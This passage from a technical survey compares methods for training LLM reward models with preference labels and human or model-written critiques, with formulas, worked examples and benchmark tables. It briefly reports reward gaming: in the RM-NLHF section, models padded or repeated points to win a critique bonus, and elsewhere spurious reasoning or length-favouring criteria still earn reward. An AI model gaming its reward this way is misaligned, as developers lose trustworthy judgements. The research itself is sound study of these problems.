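| Scalar model, one million labels | 76.0% |
| Immediate verdict, same labels | 79.2% |
| *GRAM-R²* without critiques | 80.4% |
| *GRAM-R²*, with the reward model writing its own critiques in step 4 | 84.1% |
| Full *GRAM-R²* | 85.7% |

Critiques account for about five points, and most of that gain remains when the reward model writes its own critiques for the unlabelled data.

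In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues used the same 100,000 labelled pairs and changed only the model that wrote the critiques. RM-Bench accuracy was 64.7% with critiques from GPT-4o and 66.2% with critiques from DeepSeek-R1, which were only prompted. It was 72.6% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the HelpSteer3 critiques, and 74.8% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained the same way. Because the labels were identical, the ten-point range comes entirely from the critiques. The trained models may have learned which faults annotators care about, or they may have written in a style that a small reward model can imitate more easily.

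### What a critique can add to its label

An explaining model sees the label but not the annotator's reason $h$. Its critique therefore has the same probability whatever that reason was:

$$P(c \mid d, l, h) = P(c \mid d, l)$$

The label can still rule out some reasons. Suppose answer A is accurate and long, while answer B is inaccurate, short and friendly. Before seeing the label, the explaining model might give a 50% chance that the annotator will decide on accuracy, 30% on length and 20% on tone. If the label favours A, tone can't have decided it. The chances become 62.5% for accuracy and 37.5% for length, but the label can't distinguish between these two because both favour A.

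If the explaining model always writes the most likely reason, it will cite accuracy every time and be wrong about the annotator's reason in 37.5% of such cases. A developer who wants an accurate policy may still prefer critiques that ignore the annotators' taste for length. But the emphasis on accuracy then comes from the explaining model, and the critiques would mislead a developer who wants to learn what people like.

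The explaining model's knowledge is enough to write a useful critique when one answer contains an error that the model can find and that almost anyone would consider decisive. The label makes the search easier because the model can concentrate on the rejected answer. If a program fails on empty input, a critique that identifies this is useful even if the annotator noticed the failure in a different way.

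A plausible but wrong reason is more likely in three situations:

- The choice depends on taste or on something only the annotator knows, such as what they meant by a vague question.
- The explaining model can't check the answers. One critique in *GRAM-R²* concerns a multiple-choice law question. It states that one answer correctly selects option F and that the other misses a nuance. A model that knew the label could write both remarks without knowing any law.
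- The label is mistaken. The explaining model then has to find fault with the better answer, and the selection formula may favour an invented fault because it is specific.

Critiques written with the label in view can also teach a bad habit. When the reward model judges a new pair, it has to write its critique before it knows which answer people preferred. If the explaining model writes critique $c$ with probability $q(c \mid d, l)$, supervised training teaches the reward model a mixture:

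$$\pi(c \mid d) = P(A \mid d)\,q(c \mid d, A) + P(B \mid d)\,q(c \mid d, B)$$

Suppose the reward model can determine only that A has a 70% chance of being preferred. It will write a critique favouring A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the critique opens by calling A "mostly helpful" and B "partially helpful", that opening has in effect determined the verdict, and the rest of the critique justifies it. Reinforcement learning can weaken this tendency by rewarding analyses that lead to the right verdict, but *GRAM-R²* uses only supervised training.

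### Agreement in place of labels

*ConsistRM* removes the human label from the reward and uses the reward model's agreement with itself. For each pair, the model writes eight critiques with verdicts, counted as -1 for the first answer and +1 for the second. The training program also keeps the labels it inferred for that pair in earlier rounds. The new inferred label is

$$\hat{l} = \text{sign}\big(\text{mean of current verdicts} + \text{mean of earlier inferred labels}\big)$$

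If three of the eight verdicts favour the second answer, the mean of all eight is -0.25. If the earlier labels were +1, +1, +1 and -1, their mean is 0.5. The two means add up to 0.25, which is positive, so the inferred label favours the second answer even though most current verdicts favour the first. Verdicts that match the inferred label earn 1 and the others earn -1.

The most typical critiques receive a second reward of 0.1 if their verdict matches the inferred label. To measure typicality, a separate model converts each critique into a vector that represents its meaning, and the program ranks critiques by how similar they are to the rest.

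| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote of current verdicts | 71.7 |
| Inferred labels with memory | 72.2 |
| Inferred labels with memory, plus critique reward | 73.5 |

The full method beat training on human labels by one point, but it still used those labels to remove pairs that the model always judged correctly, which left about 12,000 pairs.

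Rewarding agreement among the model's own verdicts can't teach it anything new about what people prefer. If six of eight verdicts are right, training pushes the model towards getting all eight right, but if only two are right, it pushes the model towards getting none right. The main benefit is more stable judgement. With Qwen3-4B, *ConsistRM* beat training on labels by 5.0 points on JudgeBench, which tests both answer orders, and by less than half a point on any other benchmark.

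The inferred labels reportedly matched 80% of the human labels at the start of training and 92% near the end. The starting figure is surprisingly high, because Lai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B matches only 73% of HelpSteer3's validation labels. Removing the pairs it always got right should also have left a harder set. Further selection of the pairs may explain the difference.

Typical critiques can also repeat the same oversight. In one example, a user asks whether "the NHI" works top-down or bottom-up. The preferred answer explains that national health insurance systems can combine both. The other answer calls Taiwan's system bottom-up because people's premiums fund it, which is an odd use of the term. The model chose the Taiwan answer before training and the preferred answer afterwards, but its critiques both times called the Taiwan answer's content accurate.

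### Criteria rewarded for leading to the label

A reward model can also learn to write the standards by which it judges. The 4-billion-parameter model in *CE-RM* first reads only the prompt and writes a set of criteria. It then applies them to one answer at a time and gives a score from 0 to 10 in steps of half a point. During training, it writes four sets of criteria per prompt and uses each set to score both answers twice. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scores higher:

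$$r_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[s^c_j > s^r_k\big]$$

Here $n$ is 2, and $s^c_j$ and $s^r_k$ are scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Suppose that under one set of criteria the preferred Spain answer scores 7 and 6, and the England answer scores 3 and 6.5. The Spain answer wins three of the four comparisons, so the reward for the criteria is 0.75. Each evaluation also gets a reward, equal to the fraction of the other answer's scores that fall on the correct side of its own score.

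The training data are about 5,700 pairs from a Skywork preference dataset. The researchers kept a pair only if Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, scored the preferred answer higher in all nine comparisons under at least one of three sets of criteria. This filter removes many mistaken labels, but it also removes genuine preferences that Qwen3-Max can't explain. Qwen3-Max also wrote the critiques and criteria for a first stage of supervised training.

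Averaged over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 76.5% after the first stage and to 81.1% after reinforcement learning. When the final model used criteria written by the first-stage model, it scored 80.0%. Better criteria therefore contributed about one point of the gain from reinforcement learning, and better use of the criteria contributed about 3.5.

A bad criterion can earn a high reward because the reward depends only on the order of the scores. For example, "Gives plenty of detail" is rewarded whenever the preferred answer is longer. An irrelevant criterion can also be rewarded because the model ranks the answers correctly without its help. Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly 85% of the time with a relevant criterion and 80% with an irrelevant one. In a single independent comparison, the relevant criterion does better 17% of the time, the irrelevant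 one does better 12% of the time, and they tie otherwise. Many comparisons would reveal the difference, but *CE-RM* makes only four per set.

A model that writes its criteria before seeing the answers can't tailor them to a particular answer, such as by favoring lists because one answer has a bulleted list. It can still learn that asking for "clear formatting" is usually rewarded.

Rubric-ARM, the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, alternates between training a rubric writer and training a judge, keeping the other fixed each time. The rubric writer is rewarded when the judge picks the response labelled as preferred. Alternating makes training more stable, but a judge that favours long answers will reward rubrics that emphasise detail.

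### Turning comparisons into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer, and a reward model that only compares two answers doesn't directly provide one. Comparing every pair of $n$ answers takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgements, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. The table compares this approach and RRM's two shortcuts with methods that need only one judgement per answer.

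| Method | Judgements for 8 answers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 28 | A win rate or rating for each answer |
| Compare each answer with four random opponents | 32 | A rougher win rate for each answer |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | The best answer only |
| Compare each answer with one reference answer | 8 | The chance that each answer beats the reference |
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | A score for each answer |

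Random opponents save nothing with 8 answers, but with 16 they reduce 120 comparisons to 64.

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with *GRAM-R²* by comparing its answers with a reference answer, which the policy wrote by choosing its most probable token at each step. The reward for a new answer was the probability the reward model assigned to it being better than the reference. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a baseline model's, the policy won 15.6% of comparisons, compared with 10.2% for a policy trained with the scalar model and 11.6% for one trained with the immediate-verdict model. If every new answer clearly beats the reference, all the rewards are close to 1 and barely distinguish the answers.

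### Scores that put the pair in order

Pointwise scoring avoids comparisons, but training it seems to require human ratings. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, use preference pairs instead. The reward model reads each answer separately and writes four critiques, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. A score for the chosen answer earns 1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the chosen answer's average. Otherwise the reward is -1:

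$$r^c_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^c_i > \bar{s}^r + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r^r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^r_j < \bar{s}^c - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, with a margin $\delta$ of zero:

| Answer | Four scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (chosen) | 7, 6, 8, 5 | 6.5 | 1, 1, 1, -1 |
| England (rejected) | 4, 6, 7, 3 | 5.0 | 1, 1, -1, 1 |

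GRPO then compares rewards within each row. The critique that gave the Spain answer a 5 and the one that gave the England answer a 7 each get an advantage of -1.73, and the other six get +0.58.

Song and colleagues trained three kinds of 32-billion-parameter model on the same 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the scalar Bradley–Terry model scored 71.6, the reasoning model that compares two answers scored 77.7, and *IRPM*, which rates each answer separately, scored 77.1. Rating answers separately instead of comparing them therefore lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points, although accuracy fell by 4.7 points on RM-Bench and rose by 3.5 on JudgeBench.

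These results aren't based on binary labels alone, because the researchers dropped weak preferences and set $\delta$ to 1 for "much better" pairs. Tests with an 8-billion-parameter model show how much this helped:

| Training | Average of RM-Bench and JudgeBench |
|---|---|
| None | 67.6 |
| All pairs, direction only | 70.7 |
| Stronger preferences, direction only | 72.9 |
| Stronger preferences, with larger margins for "much better" | 74.0 |

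About half of the improvement came from the direction of preferences and half from their strength.

The main advantage is speed in policy training. Song and colleagues measured the time taken by three reward models of the same size:

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 hours | 38 hours | 59 hours |
| RM-R1, comparing two answers | 60 hours | 108 hours | 168 hours |
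| *IRPM* | 82 hours | 47 hours | 129 hours |

When the 32-billion-parameter model scored answers separately, it gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons. Averaging eight scores per answer reduced ties to 0.5% and raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but took eight times the compute.

### Why rewarding larger gaps can fail

Song and colleagues also tried a reward that increases with the gap, the logistic function $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$. This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but training collapsed as the scores spread towards the extremes.

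GRPO contributes to this. Suppose the rejected answer always scores 3 and the chosen answer scores 8, 8, 9 and 9. All four scores order the pair correctly and earn almost the same reward, 0.993 for each 8 and 0.998 for each 9. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the difference, so each 8 gets an advantage of -1 and each 9 gets +1.

The reward would favour extreme scores even without this effect. If 88% of people prefer one answer, the average reward for a gap $\Delta$ is

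$$0.88\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.12\,\sigma(-\Delta) = 0.12 + 0.76\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

which always rises with $\Delta$. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss takes the logarithm of the probability, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so its best gap in this case is 2.

*IRPM* was most stable with a fixed reward, but *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result. Its method also compares each score with the other answer's average, but a correctly ordered score earns 1.2 if the gap is at most 2 and 1.4 if it is larger. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this graded reward stayed stable, while one that earned a fixed 1.3 for any correct order collapsed late in training.

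The two findings are compatible because the graded reward in *PaTaRM* stops growing once the gap exceeds 2, so it encourages the model to separate close scores without pushing them to the ends of the scale. But the two methods differ in their prompts, data and first stage of training, so the results don't show which reward is generally safer.

Jian and colleagues compared *PaTaRM* with scalar models trained on the same pairs, although *PaTaRM* also began with supervised training on written evaluations.

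| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 78.1 | 71.0 | 62.8 |
| Scalar model | 86.3 | 70.3 | 56.2 |
| *PaTaRM* | 84.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 |

The scalar model did better on RewardBench but was much more easily misled by style. When each model chose the best of eight answers by Qwen3-4B, the scalar model's choices won 14.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons, barely more than the 14.2% for random choices. *PaTaRM*'s choices won 20.0%. With answers by the stronger GPT-4o mini, the two reward models were almost equal.

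Another experiment suggests that some of this accuracy doesn't come from the labels. Jian and colleagues randomly reversed half of them, which removed all information about people's preferences. The scalar model's accuracy fell to chance, but *PaTaRM*'s partly recovered after an initial drop. The recovery must have come from what the model had already learned, including in the supervised stage.

### Probabilities over ratings

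*IRPM* and *PaTaRM* estimate how an answer's scores vary by sampling several critiques. An ordinal probabilistic reward instead has the model assign a probability to each rating on an ordered scale. Suppose the ratings are poor, fair and good:

| Answer | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Rejected | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The chance that the chosen answer gets the higher rating is the sum over all combinations in which it does:

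$$P(s^c > s^r) = \sum_{i > j} p_c(i)\,p_r(j) = 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.52$$

The chance of a tie is 33% and the chance of the wrong order is 15%, which leaves a 52% chance of the correct order. Training can raise that 52% directly by maximizing its logarithm, as in the Bradley–Terry loss.

Unlike a single score, this shows how uncertain the model is. An answer that is either excellent or badly wrong can have the same average rating as one that is certainly mediocre. *PaTaRM* instead averages its samples before the comparison. But even when the ratings have names, binary labels don't determine which rating an answer should get. Rating two answers poor and fair satisfies a label just as well as rating them fair and good.

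### What the numbers mean

Song and colleagues describe their scores as comparable across sets of candidates, which is true in the sense that an answer's score doesn't depend on which other answers the model is judging. But like Bradley–Terry scores, these scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Adding 2 to all eight scores in the Euro 2024 example would leave every reward unchanged.

The size of the gap is also mostly arbitrary. Halving all eight scores would leave the rewards unchanged too, if $\delta$ is zero. *CE-RM*'s rewards stay the same under any change to the scores that preserves their order. A Bradley–Terry model can learn the size of a gap from how often people disagree across similar pairs, whereas a reward for correct order is the same for a small gap and a large one. In *PaTaRM*, the threshold of 2 affects the gaps, but the developers chose it.

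The scores still have some meaning because the prompt defines them. *IRPM*'s instructions reserve 8 to 10 for nearly flawless answers and 0 to 1 for critical failures. In two examples, the model gave 7.5 to a working function with minor portability problems and 2.0 to a physics answer that multiplied where it should have divided. These scores are sensible, but they depend on how the language model interprets the instructions, and the binary labels provide no way to check whether people would also give the function a 7.5.

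Song and colleagues tested whether the scores matched the critiques. They had GPT-5 predict the scores from 2,000 critiques, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual scores. This shows that the scores summarise the critiques, but both could still differ from people's views.

As with Bradley–Terry scores, this matters mainly when a developer needs a fixed threshold or wants to compare answers to different prompts. *CE-RM* proposes adding a small number of reliably scored answers as fixed points for the scale, which would require collecting the kind of feedback these methods are meant to avoid.

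## What written critiques add to binary labels

A reasoning reward model can guess the preferred response without a sound critique, and a binary label doesn't show when this happens. Developers therefore compare the model's critiques with a person's written reasons during training and reward the ones that match. Four methods from 2026 do this, and their developers report gains of up to nine points over training on labels alone. When another team re-ran two of the methods, the gains almost disappeared. Policies trained with these reward models usually improved too, but strong language models supplied some of the information, so the gains can't be credited to human critiques alone.

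### Four rewards for a critique

All four methods use reinforcement learning and reward something in addition to a verdict that matches the label.

RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adds a bonus when a critique makes the same main points as the annotators' critique. Wang and colleagues have GPT-5 mini pick out the decisive arguments in both critiques. It then calculates $S$, the F1 score for how well the two sets of arguments match. For a verdict $v$ and a label $l$, the reward is

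$$r = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda & \text{if } v = l \text{ and } S > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if } v = l \text{ and } S \le 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } v \ne l \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. An earlier version rewarded only coverage of the annotators' arguments, and the model learned to write far too many points. With the F1 score, long training runs led it to repeat the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

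In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues use a method that *EnGRICH* calls RC-GRPO. The model lists its reasons in order of importance, and a checker matches them with the annotators' $n$ separate points, as it does when measuring rationale consistency. The reward is the average precision of the list, multiplied by the outcome reward:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[v = l] \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

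Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. The reward is highest when the list covers every human point and puts the matching reasons first.

*R-Align*, by Lai and colleagues, has an all-or-nothing reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v = l \text{ and the critique passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

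A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads a reference critique, identifies the factors that decided the comparison, and passes the new critique if it covers them.

*EnGRICH* trains a separate model to write a rubric for each pair, with one to five specific points that a good critique should make. A second trained model then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with each mark, the critique's score, called Keypoint-F1, and its reward are

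$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1+\lambda q & \text{if } v = l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5. A point that the critique gets wrong therefore lowers the score more than a point it leaves out.

### One critique scored four ways

The advertisements for Tips, the product in the earlier o3 example, show how the rewards differ. The annotators preferred answer B. They noted that A leaves out the product's name, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Suppose a reward model chooses B and gives three reasons in this order:

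1. A never mentions the product's name.
2. B has lively emojis.
3. A exceeds 100 characters.

For RM-NLHF, suppose the checker treats A's three faults as the annotators' decisive arguments. Two of the model's three arguments match two of the annotators' three, so $S$ is 0.67 and the critique receives the bonus.

For RC-GRPO, the first and third reasons match two of the four human points, which gives a reward of $(1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42$. Listing the emojis last would raise the reward to 0.50, and listing them first would lower it to 0.29.

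*R-Align* passes the critique if the reference treats the name and the character limit as decisive. If the *EnGRICH* rubric contains all four human points, two are matched and two are missing, so $q$ is 0.67 and the reward is 1.33.

| Output | Labels only | RM-NLHF | RC-GRPO | *R-Align* | *EnGRICH* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique above, choosing B | 1 | $1+\lambda$ | 0.42 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Only the remark about emojis, choosing B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
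| The critique above, choosing A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RC-GRPO and *R-Align* give a right verdict based on poor reasons the same reward as a wrong verdict, which removes the incentive to guess. But if all of a model's right verdicts rest on poor reasons, these rewards don't teach it to prefer the right verdict.

The rewards also differ in when they penalize invented faults. In RM-NLHF, a false argument lowers the F1 score if the checker counts it as one of the main arguments. In RC-GRPO, a false argument does not lower the reward if it comes after the last matching reason. In *EnGRICH*, a false claim about something outside the rubric does not affect $q$.

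All these rewards can provide a training signal on pairs where every verdict is right, whereas an outcome reward provides none. Suppose all eight verdicts on a pair are right and four of the critiques earn the RM-NLHF bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get -1, however small $\lambda$ is. *EnGRICH* omits this division, so the effect of its critique reward stays proportional to $\lambda$.

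### Why a wrong verdict earns no critique credit

If a model makes several of the annotators' points about the Tips advertisements but still chooses A, none of the four methods rewards it for those points.

One reason to limit the critique bonus to correct verdicts is that critiques leading to wrong ones are rarely sound, so rewarding them would often reward the checker's mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave RM-NLHF's bonus regardless of whether the verdict was correct, average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. The similarity between the model's critiques and human ones also stalled or declined late in training.

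Another reason is that the verdict has to follow from the critique. When Wang and colleagues removed the outcome reward from RC-GRPO and rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Policy training uses only the reward model's verdict, so a good critique doesn't help if the verdict contradicts it.

Withholding credit has two drawbacks. If a label is mistaken, a critique that correctly favours the rejected answer gets no reward. And if all eight verdicts are wrong, every critique gets zero reward, even one that missed only a single important point.

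*EnGRICH* addresses the second problem with a guided retry. The training program picks one of the eight failed critiques at random and shows the model the rubric, with each point marked as matched, missing or incorrect. The model then writes a new critique and verdict without seeing the label. If the verdict is correct, the new critique replaces the failed one. With a $q$ of 0.67, the new critique gets an advantage of +1.17 and the other seven get -0.17. Training then raises the probability of writing the new critique from the prompt and answers alone, so that the model learns to work without the marked rubric.

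Removing guided retries lowered average accuracy by about one point with each of the two base models. But retries can strengthen the effect of mistaken labels. If all eight critiques rejected the labelled answer for good reason, a retry that accepts it gets the only positive advantage in the group.

### Extending the reward to pairs without critiques

Most preference pairs have no human critique. RM-NLHF had critiques for 36,255 of its 164,062 training pairs, and *EnGRICH* for 12,000 of 60,000. The simplest approach is to reward the model's critiques on pairs that have a human critique, and only its verdicts on the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this by splitting HelpSteer3 in half, and it did worse than rewarding only verdicts on both halves. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals.

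Their alternative is the MetaRM, a copy of the reward model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number $M$. It reads the prompt, both answers and a critique, and learns to predict the full reward on pairs that have human critiques. On other pairs, a right verdict earns

$$r = 1 + \max(0, M - 1)$$

The MetaRM can add a bonus but can't override the label. For example, a prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, while a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1.

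The reward model's critiques change during training, so a MetaRM trained only at the start gradually becomes less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore update it at every step, using the reward model's new critiques of the pairs that also have human critiques. In the split-data experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 53.5% with no MetaRM, 54.9% with a fixed one and 55.5% with an updated one. Training with the updated MetaRM worked about as well as training with human critiques for the whole dataset. The experiment was an easy test of generalisation because both halves of the data came from HelpSteer3.

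*EnGRICH* extends the rubrics instead of a single number. Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger language model, first turns the human critiques into reference rubrics. The rubric writer learns to produce these from the prompt and the two answers alone. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for rubrics that rank the reward model's critiques correctly:

$$r_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\log\sigma(q_i - q_j)$$

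Here $P$ is the set of comparisons in which critique $i$ should score higher than critique $j$, and $q_i$ and $q_j$ are their scores under the new rubric. A critique with a correct verdict should always score higher than one with an incorrect verdict. On pairs with human critiques, the reference rubric also ranks critiques whose verdicts are both correct or both incorrect. On the other 48,000 pairs, only the label determines which critique should score higher.

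The accuracy gain depended on this second stage of rubric training. Freezing the rubric writer after it had learned from the reference rubrics lowered average accuracy from 69.2% to 66.2% with Qwen3-4B and from 70.3% to 66.7% with Gemma3-12B. Training on labels alone reached 65.9% and 67.4%, so the frozen rubrics added 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and lost 0.7 for Gemma3-12B. Limiting the critique reward and retries to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques removed most of the gain over labels alone for Qwen3-4B, which averaged 67.2%, and all of it for Gemma3-12B, which averaged 67.4%.

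### Accuracy compared with label-only training

The table compares each method with its developers' own label-only baseline, trained from the same base model.

| Method and base model | Benchmark | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of seven | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| RC-GRPO, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RC-GRPO, Qwen3-14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
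| RC-GRPO, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| RC-GRPO, Qwen3-30B-A3B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| *R-Align*, Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| *R-Align*, Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| *R-Align*, Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 |
| *EnGRICH*, Qwen3-4B | Average of seven | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| *EnGRICH*, Gemma3-12B | Average of seven | 67.4 | 70.3 |

(The RM-NLHF paper prints an average of 64.8 for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4.)

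The largest gain, nine points on JudgeBench, may partly reflect a weak baseline. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels alone scored 70.0%, while *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports 70.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained only in the slow mode. JudgeBench also has only 350 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about two points.

RC-GRPO and *R-Align* helped most on benchmarks where one answer contains an error. *R-Align* gained nothing on PPE-Preference, which uses the votes of ordinary users, and its 8-billion-parameter model gained less than a point on all three benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, by contrast, *EnGRICH* gained 1.3 points on RM-Bench but 6.4 on HREF, a test of instruction following based on human preferences, and 5.1 on a benchmark of writing quality. Critiques can therefore help with taste as well as errors, although the evidence on taste comes mainly from one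 method.

Critique rewards also improved soundness, which label-only training can reduce. With *R-Align*, the 14-billion-parameter model's rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell from 40.0% to 29.2%, whereas label-only training had raised it. RC-GRPO raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 25.1% to 37.2%. Some improvement is unsurprising because both measures closely resemble the training rewards. On creative-writing pairs annotated by different people, RC-GRPO's score rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, though label-only training had lowered it.

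### Smaller gains in a second team's tests

*EnGRICH* includes new runs of RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO on its own base models. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitation of 12,000 human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Labels only, GRPO | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2 | 70.3 |

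Neither earlier method clearly beat training on labels alone, and both did slightly worse with Gemma3-12B. RC-GRPO gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench with Qwen3-14B, but with Qwen3-4B it scored 73.6%, compared with 73.8% for labels alone.

Differences in data explain part of this. RC-GRPO needs human reasons for every pair, so it trained on only 12,000 pairs while the label-only model trained on 60,000. In RC-GRPO's original test, by contrast, both models trained on HelpSteer3. Matching a model trained on five times as many labels could even count in favour of critiques. But without a label-only model trained on the same 12,000 pairs, it isn't clear whether the critiques made up for the missing data or the extra labels were of little use.

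RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs in the new runs, but its original training was much longer, with 1,200 steps of 256 pairs each instead of about 940 steps of 64. The original training also started from a weak judge that reasons at length before answering. *EnGRICH* used Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off and trained only adapters (small sets of added weights) instead of the whole model. A method that depends on long training or extended reasoning could easily do worse in this setting.

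Researchers also usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. This could have lowered the two earlier methods' scores in *EnGRICH*, but it could equally have lowered the label-only baselines' scores in the original papers. It could also have inflated *EnGRICH*'s advantage of about three points, since the same team ran every method in the comparison.

Human critiques seem to work better as a standard for checking than as text to copy. Imitating them lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy below that of the untrained model. It raised Gemma3-12B's accuracy, but by less than training on labels did.

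### Effects on policies

Three of the papers report policy scores before training, after training with a label-only reward model, and after training with one that also learned from critiques:

| Reward model | Policy test | Before | Labels only | Labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-GRPO, 30B | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| RC-GRPO, 30B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
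| *R-Align*, 8B | Average of eight | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| *R-Align*, 14B | Average of eight | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| *EnGRICH*, 12B | IFEval | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| *EnGRICH*, 12B | AlpacaEval 2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| *EnGRICH*, 12B | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well above the benchmark's uncertainty of about two points, but the gain on hard prompts is not. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often include requirements such as word limits. A reward model that has learned to check these is less likely to give a bad response a high score.

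On Arena-Hard v2, Wang and colleagues directly compared a policy trained with RM-NLHF to one trained with a label-only reward model. The RM-NLHF policy won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four language-model judges. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to under six with Qwen3-Max. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference among the judges for longer answers doesn't explain its wins.

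The same two reward models differed even more when choosing among existing answers. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 77.1% without selection. This fell to 75.0% when the label-only model chose the best of eight answers, and rose to 86.0% when RM-NLHF chose.

*R-Align* does better than label-only training on average, but not on every benchmark. With the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 59.5 on Arena-Hard v2 with *R-Align* and 53.1 with labels only. On IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, it scored 26.9 with *R-Align* and 30.3 with labels only, down from 32.0 before training. With the 14-billion-parameter reward models, the two IFBench scores were equal. Lai and colleagues also found that their policies tended to get worse at mathematics, though *R-Align* reduced the loss. On AIME 2025, the policy scored 67.6 before training,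 58.3 with the 8-billion-parameter label-only reward model and 64.2 with *R-Align*.

The IFEval result for *EnGRICH* is useful because a program checks whether each answer follows its instructions, so the score doesn't depend on judgments by a language model. *EnGRICH* gained 3.3 points over label-only training, or about 18 of the test's 541 prompts. Policies trained with the new versions of RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO scored 84.1% and 83.6%, close to the label-only result. These are mostly single training runs, but more accurate reward models generally produced better policies in this experiment.

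### Human reasons and stronger models

All four methods get help from other language models, and the kind of help affects how much their results say about human critiques.

| Method | Pairs with human reasons | Guide for the other pairs | Role of other language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF | 36,255 of 164,062 | The MetaRM | GPT-5 mini compares critiques with human ones |
| RC-GRPO | All | None needed | GPT-5 splits human comments into points, and a small Qwen3 model matches them |
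| *R-Align* | Only those from HelpSteer3 | References that Gemini 3 Pro wrote from the labels | Gemini 3 Pro writes every reference, and GPT-OSS-120B checks critiques against them |
| *EnGRICH* | 12,000 of 60,000 | Learned rubrics | Qwen3.7-Max writes the reference rubrics and marks examples for the critique checker |

*R-Align* is the clearest case of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Gemini 3 Pro had annotators' reviews only for HelpSteer3. For most of the training data, it had only the label to explain, as did the explaining model in *GRAM-R²*.

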